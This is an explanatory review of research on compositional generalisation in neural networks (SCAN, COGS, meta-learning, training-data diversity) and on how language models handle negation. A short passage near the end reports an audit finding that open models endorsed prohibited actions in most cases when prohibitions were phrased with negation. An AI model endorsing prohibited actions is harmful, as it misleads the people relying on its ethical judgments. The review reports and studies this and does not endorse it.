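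Keysers and colleagues then searched for splits with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest compound divergence they could reach, about 0.7. A transformer that got 98.5% of the queries right on a random split got 17.9% right on these splits. Across many splits, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. The most common error was leaving out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?" (M3 stands for a name).

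Higher compound divergence doesn't always make a task harder. Moisio and colleagues raised it by adding variety to the training data while keeping the test the same, and accuracy went up.

The papers that introduced the three tests reach much the same conclusion. A network can score nearly 100% on new sentences like those it was trained on and still be unable to recombine their parts, so an ordinary test score is poor evidence that it has learned a composition function. Lake and Baroni also stress that the networks generalised very well from few examples when the test resembled the training data. SCAN, COGS and CFQ are still used as standard tests, for instance in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

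### How much was due to the training setup

Some of the low scores came from how researchers trained the networks. Kim and Linzen ended training when the error on familiar kinds of sentence stopped falling, a common practice called early stopping. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that accuracy on new combinations keeps rising long after that point. When they turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else, the COGS score rose from 35% to 65%. With a few more changes, such as a fixed learning rate and a different scaling of the word and position embeddings, it reached 81%.

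This did not show up in ordinary test scores. Three versions that differed only in how they scaled the embeddings all scored 100% on familiar kinds of sentence, but between 62% and 80% on new combinations. COGS has no separate validation set for new combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to compare settings on the test sentences themselves, which may have made the 81% score slightly too high. The increase to 65% did not require such tuning.

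*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) breaks the 81% down into 95% on the lexical cases and 0% on all three structural ones. Better training thus removed most of the lexical failure but did not reduce the structural failure. Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a network with no structural generalisation can score up to 86%.

On SCAN's longer sequences, the improvement was partial. Csordás and colleagues gave a transformer the distances between words instead of their absolute positions. Its score rose to 100% when training included sequences of up to 26 actions, but only to 20% with the original limit of 22. With the lower limit, about 80% of the test commands contain combinations that never appear in training, so a network that solved only the other commands would score 20%. On the hardest CFQ splits, the same improvements raised the average from 19% to 20%.

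### How much was due to the output format

A logical form can be written in many equivalent ways, and Wu and colleagues show that the choice affects the scores. COGS writes x3 as three separate symbols, "x", "_" and "3". After a comma, "x" occurs 44,846 times in the training data, while the most frequent name, "Emma", occurs 4,279 times, so a network learns to predict "x" there. Removing the "x" and the "_" left the meaning of the logical forms unchanged but raised a transformer's accuracy from 74% to 92% on names that it had seen only as subjects and had to handle as objects in the test. For names seen only by themselves, accuracy rose from 62% to 81%.

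The format also interferes with the deeper nesting cases. Deeper sentences are longer, so their logical forms need position numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which adds higher numbers without any deeper nesting. Accuracy rose from close to zero to well above the best published results. Kim and Linzen had thought the unfamiliar numbers were a minor problem because only 0.5% of the errors on these cases had the right structure with the wrong numbers. But in 90% of the errors the network had stopped too early, which is consistent with a difficulty with length.

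"The cake on the table burned" is hard because phrases like "on the table" never come early in a training sentence, so the network is never trained on "nmod" with a low number like x1 and never has to produce it first. Wu and colleagues moved some of these phrases to the front of training sentences and scattered the filler word "um" in others, which shifts the numbers. This raised the transformer's accuracy from 0% to 20.5%. Adding phrases of another type, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", raised it to 24.7%. Accuracy reached 82.7% when they gave those phrases the same "nmod" label as "on the table", but in that version "painting" behaves like one more preposition, so the test has become lexical rather than structural.

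Wu and colleagues attribute most of the failure on this case to the numbering. Its share appears smaller from their own figures, because nearly 80% of the sentences were still wrong after the two changes that targeted only position. Their revised test, ReCOGS, uses random numbers and accepts any consistent numbering as correct. On this case in ReCOGS, the transformer scored an average of 4.5% and a recurrent network 13.4%.

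Moisio and colleagues then tested whether position explained the gain from phrases like "painting the spaceship". Accuracy was 32% when these phrases appeared in both subjects and objects, a little higher than in the original experiment, but only 0.2% when they appeared in subjects alone. This suggests that training on modifiers early in the sentence isn't enough. Moisio and colleagues think the network needs training examples with various kinds of noun phrase in both positions before it treats them as interchangeable.

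## Training that lets networks handle new combinations

If training on more varied noun phrases can help a transformer with "The cake on the table burned", some failures on SCAN and COGS may come from how the networks were trained rather than from what their architecture can represent. Several research groups have tested this by changing how a standard network is trained.

### Practice on invented grammars

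SCAN's "jump" test requires a network to use a newly learned verb in new commands, but the training data give it no practice at this. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, provided that practice through meta-learning, which trains a network on a long series of small learning problems so that it gets better at solving new ones.

Each problem is an "episode" with its own randomly generated grammar, which the network never sees. It receives up to 14 study examples, each an instruction with the correct output, and then has to answer new instructions. One grammar, which Lake and Baroni kept for testing, turns made-up words into coloured circles:

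- "Dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "lug" means BLUE.
- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
- "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" translates to BLUE GREEN RED GREEN, because "kiki" applies to all of "wif blicket dax". To get this right, the network has to work out the scope of "kiki" as well as its meaning.

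Training covered 100,000 episodes. A word that means RED in one episode may mean GREEN or "repeat" in the next, so memorising its meaning doesn't help. A general way of inferring meanings from the study examples and combining them helps in every episode. During the test the weights stay fixed, and the network can learn only from the study examples. It is an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights.

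Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who produced exactly the right circles 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its possible answers. In the best of ten runs, its most probable answer was always right. On outputs longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network scored 77.8%.

People and the network also made some of the same mistakes. Both sometimes treated every word as the name of a colour, which accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. With "kiki", both sometimes kept the colours in the order of the words (23.3% of people's errors with that word and 13.8% of the network's). But Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make these kinds of errors about as often as people did, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the network works as people do. A symbolic model with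 hand-written rules and the same biases predicted people's answers on this task equally well. The perfect run is more relevant to composition because it shows that a standard transformer can learn to apply new functions to new arguments.

Lake and Baroni applied the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words of the same type between episodes, so that a verb could stand for a different action each time. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

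| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new verb "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 6.08 | 0.87 |

These gains are very large, especially on SCAN. But the shuffling relies on knowing which words belong to the same type, and the researchers supplied that small piece of grammar.

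Networks trained with the same method got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni explain that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if its test items are unlike its study examples. Shuffling words gives the network practice with new words in familiar structures, but not with new structures. The invented grammars did vary in structure, and on those tasks the network could handle longer outputs. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack systematic composition. Lake and Baroni present their result as an answer to that argument, but say it doesn't meet every challenge Fodor and Pylyshyn raised.

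### Many ways to build a phrase

Moisio and colleagues tried to fix the structural failures by changing only the training data. They define the type diversity of a kind of phrase as the number of different constructors, or grammatical rules, that build it. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one constructor, which joins a determiner to a noun. "A cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" come from another. Adding the word "hedgehog" to the data doesn't change the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding phrases like "a man that painted a spaceship" increases it.

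COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like "a cat", and phrases like "a cat on a mat". A network that has to use "hedgehog" in a new position can learn from hundreds of other nouns that appear in both positions, but it has only two other kinds of phrase to learn from when it has to use one like "the cake on the table" in a new position. Moisio and colleagues suspected that this imbalance, rather than anything about structure itself, made the structural case so much harder.

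They added new kinds of phrase to the training data one after another, while phrases like "on the table" still appeared only in grammatical objects. Each row below includes the additions from the rows above it, and the figures are averages over 12 runs.

| Training data | Correct on "The cake on the table burned" and similar sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, with 60% more sentences | 1.7 |
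| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2 |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 |

The first row controls for the amount of data. The score without the extra sentences was 2.1%, so adding more examples of the same kinds made no difference. The tenses are another control, because they add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases. They raised the score by four points, which is less than half the usual spread between runs. The invented phrases used nonsense words in place of prepositions and had their own symbols in the logical form, so the network still had to generalize to new structures to reach 92.4%.

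In this case at least, a standard transformer needs more varied training data, not the built-in parser that the title of *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* suggests.

Moisio and colleagues then compared words and structures directly in SCAN. They made 120 training sets, nearly all of similar size, and varied the number of constructors at three levels (verbs, verb phrases and whole clauses). The tests used a verb ("jump"), a verb phrase construction ("opposite", as in "run opposite right") and an invented clause construction that reorders three phrases. Each appeared in training only in its simplest use. With little diversity at the relevant level, accuracy was about 0% to 3%. With more diversity, accuracy rose to between 60% and 90%, in much the same way for the verb and the two structures.

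This comparison probably makes structural generalisation look a little easier than it is. Each construction in SCAN has its own marker word, so learning "opposite" is similar to learning a new word that takes arguments. The COGS case has three such words ("in", "on" and "beside"), and the difficulty is handling a familiar phrase in a new position.

Diversity can also lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in the data, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76% as the number of extra verb phrase constructors rose from 0 to 90. The datasets were all about the same size, so those with more constructors had fewer examples of each.

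The results were more modest on SLOG, a test that Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) built by adding 17 structural cases to COGS. On the cases that Moisio and colleagues used, more diverse data and a simpler output format raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on one case with nested relative clauses rose from near zero to around 80%. For sentences with a relative clause in the subject, extra noun phrases raised accuracy only from 0% to 1.8%. Type diversity evidently doesn't explain everything, and Moisio and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that enough diversity would bring transformers to human level.

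### Whether the structural tests are fair

If a network can't solve a task because the training data are too poor, the task may be unfair. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed a standard of fairness, which Moisio and colleagues describe in detail. It uses a simple learner, a lookup table that records what each step of composition does with each argument in the training data. A training set is fair if the table then covers every step the test requires.

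By this standard, the lexical cases in COGS are fair. The rule that joins a subject to a verb has already taken arguments with the logical form of "the cake", so it can also take "the hedgehog", which has the same form. It has never taken an argument with the longer logical form of "the cake on the table", and the rule's table has no entry for that form. All three structural cases are therefore unfair.

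Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, defend a similar view with an example from English. Most adjectives that can follow "is" can also come before a noun ("the cat is sleepy", "the sleepy cat"), but "asleep" can't, since nobody says "the asleep cat". A learner who has seen an adjective only after "is" therefore can't be sure whether it can come before a noun. Likewise, if a network's training data contain "on the table" only in objects, the data don't show whether English allows it in subjects.

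ReCOGS also tries to explain why the lexical cases are easy, using the name "Paula", which a transformer had seen only in isolation. Two changes to the training data made this task hard.

| Training data | "Paula" as subject (%) | "Paula" as object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92 | 81 |
| "Paula" has a logical form like a verb's | 3 | 19 |
| No name ever appears as a subject | 22 | 40 |

So the network needs evidence that "Paula" is a name and of where names can go. COGS contains no evidence that phrases like "on the table" can appear in subjects. T5, a pretrained language model, got 76% of such examples right on ReCOGS. Jabbar and colleagues attribute this to T5 having already seen such subjects in pretraining. They conclude that the structural case isn't a well-posed test for a network trained only on COGS.

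Moisio and colleagues think this standard is too strict. They agree that a training set that meets Geiger and colleagues' condition is fair, but think one that doesn't may be fair too. People can understand a sentence whose subject is a long clause with a structure they have never encountered in that position, and a standard that rules out such tests would leave structural generalisation untested. They add that Jabbar and colleagues' experiments show only that this structural case is harder than the lexical one.

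The comparison with people is uneven, because people have years of varied English behind them and the network has only COGS. Moisio and colleagues' result is a better argument. Their network scored 92.4% even though none of the training sentences had "on the table" in a subject, so the lookup table would still have failed. When five or six other kinds of noun phrase appear freely as both subjects and objects, a ban on noun phrases with "on the table" in subjects would be a strange exception. Such exceptions exist, as "asleep" shows, so the data make the intended answer likely but don't prove it. The original data, with only three kinds of phrase, hardly even make it likely. The network's score of zero on the original COGS case is therefore poor evidence that transformers can't generalise to new structures.

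### Which combinations training has to cover

In some artificial tasks, researchers can prove what the training data leave open. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built a family of tasks from a stock of M modules, each a table of weights Θ. A task selects up to K of them, gives each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and turns a list of numbers x into the output

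Ω · max(0, Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x).

The selected tables are added together and applied to x, negative numbers in the result are set to zero, and a final table Ω, the same for all tasks, produces the answer. There are 906,192 ways to choose six modules out of 32. A plain feedforward network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce the answer for selections that were absent from its training data.

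Given enough data, larger networks did better on new selections, even though they can also memorise more. The number of training tasks needed for near-perfect results grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate the whole family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to M, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that gradient descent will find them, though it usually did in these experiments.

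The networks succeeded only when every module appeared somewhere in training and no group of modules appeared only with one another. Suppose modules 1 to 8 combine only among themselves in training, as do modules 9 to 16. Redhardt and colleagues prove that different sets of modules can then fit all the training data perfectly and still disagree about tasks that mix the two groups, so no learner could know which answer is right. Accuracy also fell when some modules were rare in training, but not when a few appeared more often than the rest.

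The researchers next tested whether the networks' internal activity represented the parts of each task. They trained a linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums, to recover the selected modules and their strengths from the activity in a hidden layer. It worked well on new tasks (R² between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect), even when the network had received only worked examples of a task. The same kind of decoder could recover nothing from the examples themselves. In networks that failed on new selections, the modules and strengths were harder to recover, even if the input had specified the modules. The same measure partly predicted which kinds of prompt four image generators could handle, such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt (R² between 0.49 and 0.76). These are correlations, so they don't establish that networks succeed because their parts can be linearly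 decoded.

Composition in this task is also much simpler than in language. The modules are added together, so their order doesn't matter, and no module takes another's result as input. The task has no equivalent of the difference between "not very good" and "very much not good".

### A check with pictures

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied image recognition and separated the amount of data from its variety. Their networks had to name two properties of a picture, such as an object's shape and colour. The researchers chose how many values each property could take and how many combinations of values appeared in training.

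When each property had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising coloured digits dropped by about 78% on new ones. In a similar set-up with even fewer combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% when the researchers supplied four times as many pictures of the same combinations. Adding values or combinations helped much more. When the training data covered more than three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. The researchers picked the best version of each network by its score on the new combinations, so these results, if anything, understate the failures.

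The networks' internal vectors changed as the variety grew. At first they hardly separated the properties. With moderate variety, a classifier could read off each property, but the vectors didn't combine in a regular way. With high variety, the vector for a picture became close to a sum of one vector for each property:

u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square).

A sum makes new combinations easy. If the network has vectors for a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, then

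u(red, square) = u(red, circle) + u(blue, square) − u(blue, circle),

and it has never needed to see a red square. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to get all the others right. But the networks arrived at such vectors only after training on most of the combinations, so the efficient solution was itself expensive to learn. The pretrained vision models CLIP and DINOv2 had it in part, scoring above 90% on some properties and well below that on others.

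Percentages give a misleading comparison between needing three quarters of the combinations and Redhardt and colleagues' result, where networks could often manage after training on a small fraction. With 1% of the 906,192 possible selections of six modules from 32, each module still appears in about 1,700 training tasks, with many different partners. A shape that can take ten colours has only ten possible partners, and 1% of ten is less than one. The number of different partners each part has had in training is probably a better guide than the share of combinations covered.

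### New sequences with familiar results

A new combination can also have the same effect as one seen in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps the vowels and "mode" returns the most frequent letter. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, applying filter, then mode, then sort gives the same answer as applying mode, then sort, then filter. The researchers call two such sequences composition equivalent. A network that learned the first in training can get the second right without composing anything new.

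Networks trained only on final answers scored close to 0% when none of the test sequences had an equivalent in training, and roughly 80% when all of them did. In another set of tasks, each function swapped letters using a random one-to-one table, so sequences were almost never equivalent. After training on 80% of the sequences, networks trained only on final answers got none of the remaining 20% right, even for sequences of just two functions. Networks trained to write out the result of each step were nearly perfect on the same test.

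Equivalences are easy to overlook. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their answers matched on at least 1% of inputs. When they instead required a match on at least 95%, a test that supposedly shared no equivalences with the training data gave a score of 84%. Overlooked equivalences may also explain some of the high scores in earlier work.

Writing out the steps didn't help with everything. Accuracy also fell when functions appeared in different positions in training and testing, for both kinds of network. Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch at each position as

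Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is how often function i takes that position in training and qᵢ how often it does in the test. They then average over positions. A function that comes first in half of the test sequences but only a tenth of the training sequences adds 0.8 to the sum for that position. If it never comes first in training, the sum is infinite. The greater the mismatch, the lower the accuracy. Equivalences made the decline steeper, apparently because they encourage shortcuts that depend on position.

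A larger model showed a similar pattern on real code. Pruthi and colleagues further trained Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, to predict the output of programs. Its accuracy on unseen programs rose substantially if this training included other programs that compute the same function, and very little if it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern. The programs differed in many other ways, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence alone caused the difference in accuracy.

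The score of zero on letter tables seems to conflict with Redhardt and colleagues' success, since both studies trained networks on final answers alone. The most likely reason is that Redhardt and colleagues' modules add up in one step, while each letter table needs the result of the one before. A network can learn from varied data to add up parts in new ways, but it seems to need training on the steps as well to carry out a chain of operations.

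### When to expect failure

Across these experiments, more data of the same kind does little to help networks handle new combinations. The results suggest that a network is likely to fail when a part was rare in training or appeared with few other parts, or when the part has to take a position that neither it nor many other phrases of its type took in training. Failure is also likely when the structure or length goes beyond anything in training. A network trained only on final answers will probably fail if a chain of familiar operations produces a result unlike any it was trained on.

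For negation, this means that a network can fail even when the words are common. A network that has seen "not" before hundreds of adjectives should be able to negate a new one, provided that it has seen the new adjective in enough other constructions. The failure to translate "I am not daxy" fits this prediction. A network that can negate any adjective might still misread "not" before a long clause, even one made of common words, if its training text rarely negated anything but adjectives.

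The architecture still affects how much variety a network needs. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain feedforward networks, and Moisio and colleagues doubt that their results apply to every other architecture. The predictions are much easier to check on small networks because researchers can inspect the training data line by line. Pruthi and colleagues point out that outsiders mostly don't know what text large language models were trained on, so they can't tell whether a correct answer came from a new combination or a familiar one.

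## Language models given negated prompts

BERT fills in missing words, so researchers can test how it handles "not" by giving it a negated sentence with a gap. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, put 18 nouns into pairs of sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", then compared the probabilities BERT assigned to a true and a false ending. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences but none of the negated ones. For example, it rated "bird" as more probable than "tree" even after "A robin is not a", where "bird" is the false ending.

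The nouns came from a 1983 experiment on people, which measured a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and depends on how well the word fits its context. By this measure, "bird" also fit better than "tree" after "not". People's first reaction therefore looks much like BERT's, although they know that a robin isn't a tree when they have time to think.

A later brain study supplied a few sentences that are more natural to say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The larger version of BERT preferred the true ending in all the natural negated sentences and in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". The reported percentages are consistent with only eight sentences of each kind. Ettinger suspects that BERT did better on the natural sentences because similar statements are more common in its training text. Even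 for the natural sentence about smokers, BERT's five most likely endings included both "easy" and "difficult".

Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran a much larger test in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserting "not" or a similar word into fill-in-the-blank questions about 42,867 facts and comparing each model's predictions with and without it. For the larger BERT model, the rank correlation between the two lists of predictions was 0.85 to 0.89 in six of eight groups of facts, where 1 means an identical order. In most groups, adding "not" changed the order less than replacing the subject (for example, "Einstein" with "Newton").

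The top answers to the original and negated prompts were less alike. BERT's top answer stayed the same in 0.3% to 54% of cases, depending on the group, while the figure reached 89% for one version of ELMo. So BERT did react to "not", though often not sensibly. Its top answer was "silver" for what Isaac's chains are made of and "iron" for what they are not made of. It gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and about 74% after "Birds cannot".

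### Why word prediction rewards this

Pretraining lowers −log p(w | c), where w is the missing word and c is the text around it. This trains the model to predict words that people are likely to write, whether or not the sentence is true. People mostly deny things that somebody might believe, so they are more likely to write "A whale is not a fish" than "A whale is not a lamp". A word related to the subject is therefore often a good guess after "not" too. Kassner and Schütze also suspect that negated sentences are too rare in the training text. If so, the most similar sentence BERT has seen is often affirmative, and its last word is the wrong one to copy. BERT also has to fill the gap with some word.

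Kassner and Schütze tested whether the rarity of negation was the whole problem by training a BERT from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. If the text contained "x is good", the network should have been able to infer "x is not bad". It memorised about 90% of the training sentences but completed only 20% of the new ones correctly. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled 100% of new sentences correctly. Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT learns negation easily with supervision and fails without it. However, before the further training, the network did equally badly on new positive sentences, so its failure wasn't specific to negation.

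### Adding a context

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue in *Context Matters* that isolated sentences like "Birds cannot ___" test whether a model guesses the intended context, as well as whether it understands "not". Someone looking at ostriches, for example, could sensibly say "These birds cannot fly". Portele, Boila and colleagues note in *Pragmatic reasoning in context* that people seem to process negation more easily in contexts where a negative statement is appropriate.

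Gubelmann and Handschuh supplied the context in a first sentence: "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___." Repeating "sail" is clearly wrong here. Their best model, a RoBERTa with extra training on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the excluded verb in about 8% of cases. When the first sentence was positive, the model repeated its verb in about 52% of cases. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather between the two sentences raised the error rate to 30%.

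In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) found that the positive and negative versions of the prompts differed in more than negation. For example, the positive versions contained "tries to sail as often as possible". Small changes in wording also had a large effect. After a negative first sentence, BERT-large repeated the excluded verb in 3.3% of cases when the second sentence began "She likes to", and in 96.3% when it began "She really does like to". A model also got credit for understanding "not" if it wouldn't have repeated the verb anyway.

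Kletz and colleagues therefore kept only examples in which the model repeated the verb when both sentences were positive, as in "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." They then added "not" or "very" and measured the percentage of examples in which the model stopped repeating the verb.

| Change | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
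| "Not" in the first sentence (repeating is wrong) | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| "Not" in the second sentence (repeating is wrong) | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "Not" in both (repeating is natural) | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" in the second sentence (repeating is natural) | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

In BERT-base, "very" had a larger effect than "not". Only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should, and it still gave the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of cases. It also dropped the verb in 43.5% of cases with two negations, so part of its success may be a general reaction to "not". In a further control, however, "not" in the first sentence made RoBERTa-large drop the verb in 64% of cases when both sentences named the same person, compared with 2% to 11% when they named different people. The model was evidently using "not" together with information about whom the sentence described.

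The sentences in these two studies are easy to follow, though neither study compares the models with people. A native speaker checked Gubelmann and Handschuh's templates.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

Making models larger didn't help at first. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave models prompts like "Ibuprofen isn't a type of ___", each with a list of wrong answers such as "painkiller" and "medicine". If cᵢ is the model's confidence in its i-th choice, the error score is

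(sum of cᵢ over the choices on the list) / (sum of cᵢ over all k top choices).

The smallest model in the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million weights, had the lowest error. A model with 6 billion weights had an error of 0.083, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had an error of 0.172. When larger models do worse, the pattern is called inverse scaling. It may partly reflect how much the models have learned, since a model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller is less likely to give "painkiller" as a wrong answer. Truong and colleagues acknowledge the related flaw that nonsense answers count as correct if they aren't on the list of wrong answers.

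A second fill-in test, in which the model supplies a word's synonym or antonym, uses the same score and has the same flaw. In the remaining tests, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, which avoids the flaw. In one of these, it classifies two words as synonyms or antonyms. The rest are inference tests in which negation matters. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The last column shows InstructGPT's score when the prompt also drew attention to negation, for instance by stating that the question required reasoning about it.

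| Test | Guessing (%) | 6 billion weights (%) | GPT-3 (%) | InstructGPT (%) | InstructGPT, negation prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or antonym | 50 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 78.0 |
| SNLI pairs with "not" added | 33 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| MNLI pairs with "not" added | 33 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 |
| RTE pairs with "not" added | 50 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Negation of part of a sentence | 33 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
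| Negation with broader and narrower words | 50 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

Instruction tuning made a large difference on most of these tests, though InstructGPT's error on both fill-in tests was slightly higher than GPT-3's (0.195 against 0.172 on the first). Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the tuning data contained, so it may have included similar questions.

The last row is the most relevant to composition. "The man owns a dog" implies "The man owns a mammal", but "The man does not own a dog" doesn't imply "The man does not own a mammal", because he may own a cat. "Not" reverses the direction of the inference. Truong and colleagues think InstructGPT had learned the affirmative rule and applied it to negated sentences. They compare the models with chance rather than people, and note that people find some kinds of negation hard too. In a small trial, the newer ChatGPT did well on difficult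 examples, so they warn that their findings may not hold for later models.

### Answering "false" whenever there is a negation

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, generated 381,300 true and false sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between words. They varied both the negation and the facts, so partial knowledge wasn't enough to pass. The table shows an example of each kind of sentence and the percentage of that kind that each of three models classified correctly. LLaMA had only ordinary pretraining, while Vicuna and Flan-T5 were also trained on conversations or instructions.

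| Example | Correct answer | LLaMA 65B | Vicuna 13B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | True | 96.3 | 83.1 | 86.1 |
| Bills are never part of birds. | False | 3.1 | 85.1 | 96.1 |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | False | 1.3 | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | True | 99.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

LLaMA answered "true" to almost everything. The two tuned models could tell true affirmative sentences from false ones, but they answered "false" to nearly every sentence with a negation. The averaging network of 2015 had learned the same shortcut for film reviews, treating any "not" as a sign of a negative review. If the test had contained only the first three kinds of sentence, Flan-T5 would have seemed to understand negation very well.

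Many of the sentences are strange, such as "Officers are not members of laws in any context". Two native speakers who checked 220 of them understood at least 92% and agreed with the intended answer about 90% of the time. But one thought only 20% were sentences anyone might say, and the other thought 46% were. The odd wording may have lowered the models' scores, but it can't easily explain why their errors were so one-sided.

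### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

In July 2026, Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "must" (*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*). One item states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is correct that Savir will probably be there. They then negated the question in two ways, with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that…?") and with a separate word ("Is it not correct that…?"), and counted the same answer as right for both.

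Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Some of the strongest models had the largest gaps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

These drops in accuracy are poor evidence that the models can't process "not". "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" sounds like a request for agreement, and many English speakers would answer "yes", which the benchmark counts as wrong. A model answering at random would score about 50%. Sonnet's 17.5% suggests that it consistently answered the question in this other sense, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Hasan and colleagues mention this ambiguity. But it may not explain everything, because accuracy on "Is it not probable that…?" was 56.5%, in line with the unambiguous forms.

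A cleaner comparison is between "Is it true that…?" questions, where average accuracy was 71.0%, and "Is it false that…?" questions, where it was 58.4%. People might also find the negated questions hard, since one template produces questions like "Is it false that it is not probable that Savir will not be at the party?", but the benchmark has no human scores for comparison. Many models were also biased towards "yes" or towards "no". Only nine of the 29 beat chance both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no", and only ten did when negated questions were excluded.

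Hasan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. García-Ferrero and colleagues asked models to answer "true" or "false" immediately, so both sets of results describe answers given with little or no prior reasoning. Models that reason first may do considerably better, as Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers did when they wrote out each step.

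Negation matters more when it expresses a prohibition. Hasan and colleagues report that *When prohibitions become permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), an audit of ethical decisions, found that open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under the more complex "compound" negation. Prohibitions are an ordinary use of "not", so strange wording is less likely to explain these errors than errors on "A robin is not a tree". A bias towards answering "yes" could still explain some of them.

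### What training and prompting can fix

One remedy is to penalise the wrong word directly. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, used grammatical rules to negate sentences from Wikipedia and gave BERT each original followed by its negation, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." Training then lowered

−log(1 − p("soul")).

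This penalty is 0.69 if BERT gives "soul" a probability of 50%, and 0.05 if it gives 5%. In other examples the second sentence wasn't negated, and training kept BERT's predictions close to its original ones.

On Kassner and Schütze's negated questions, the average share of first answers that the negation ruled out fell from 9% to 4%. The starting figure looks low because BERT doesn't know most of the facts. It answered only about 17% of the ordinary questions correctly, both before and after the extra training. Extra training without the new penalty accounted for about one point of the five-point drop.

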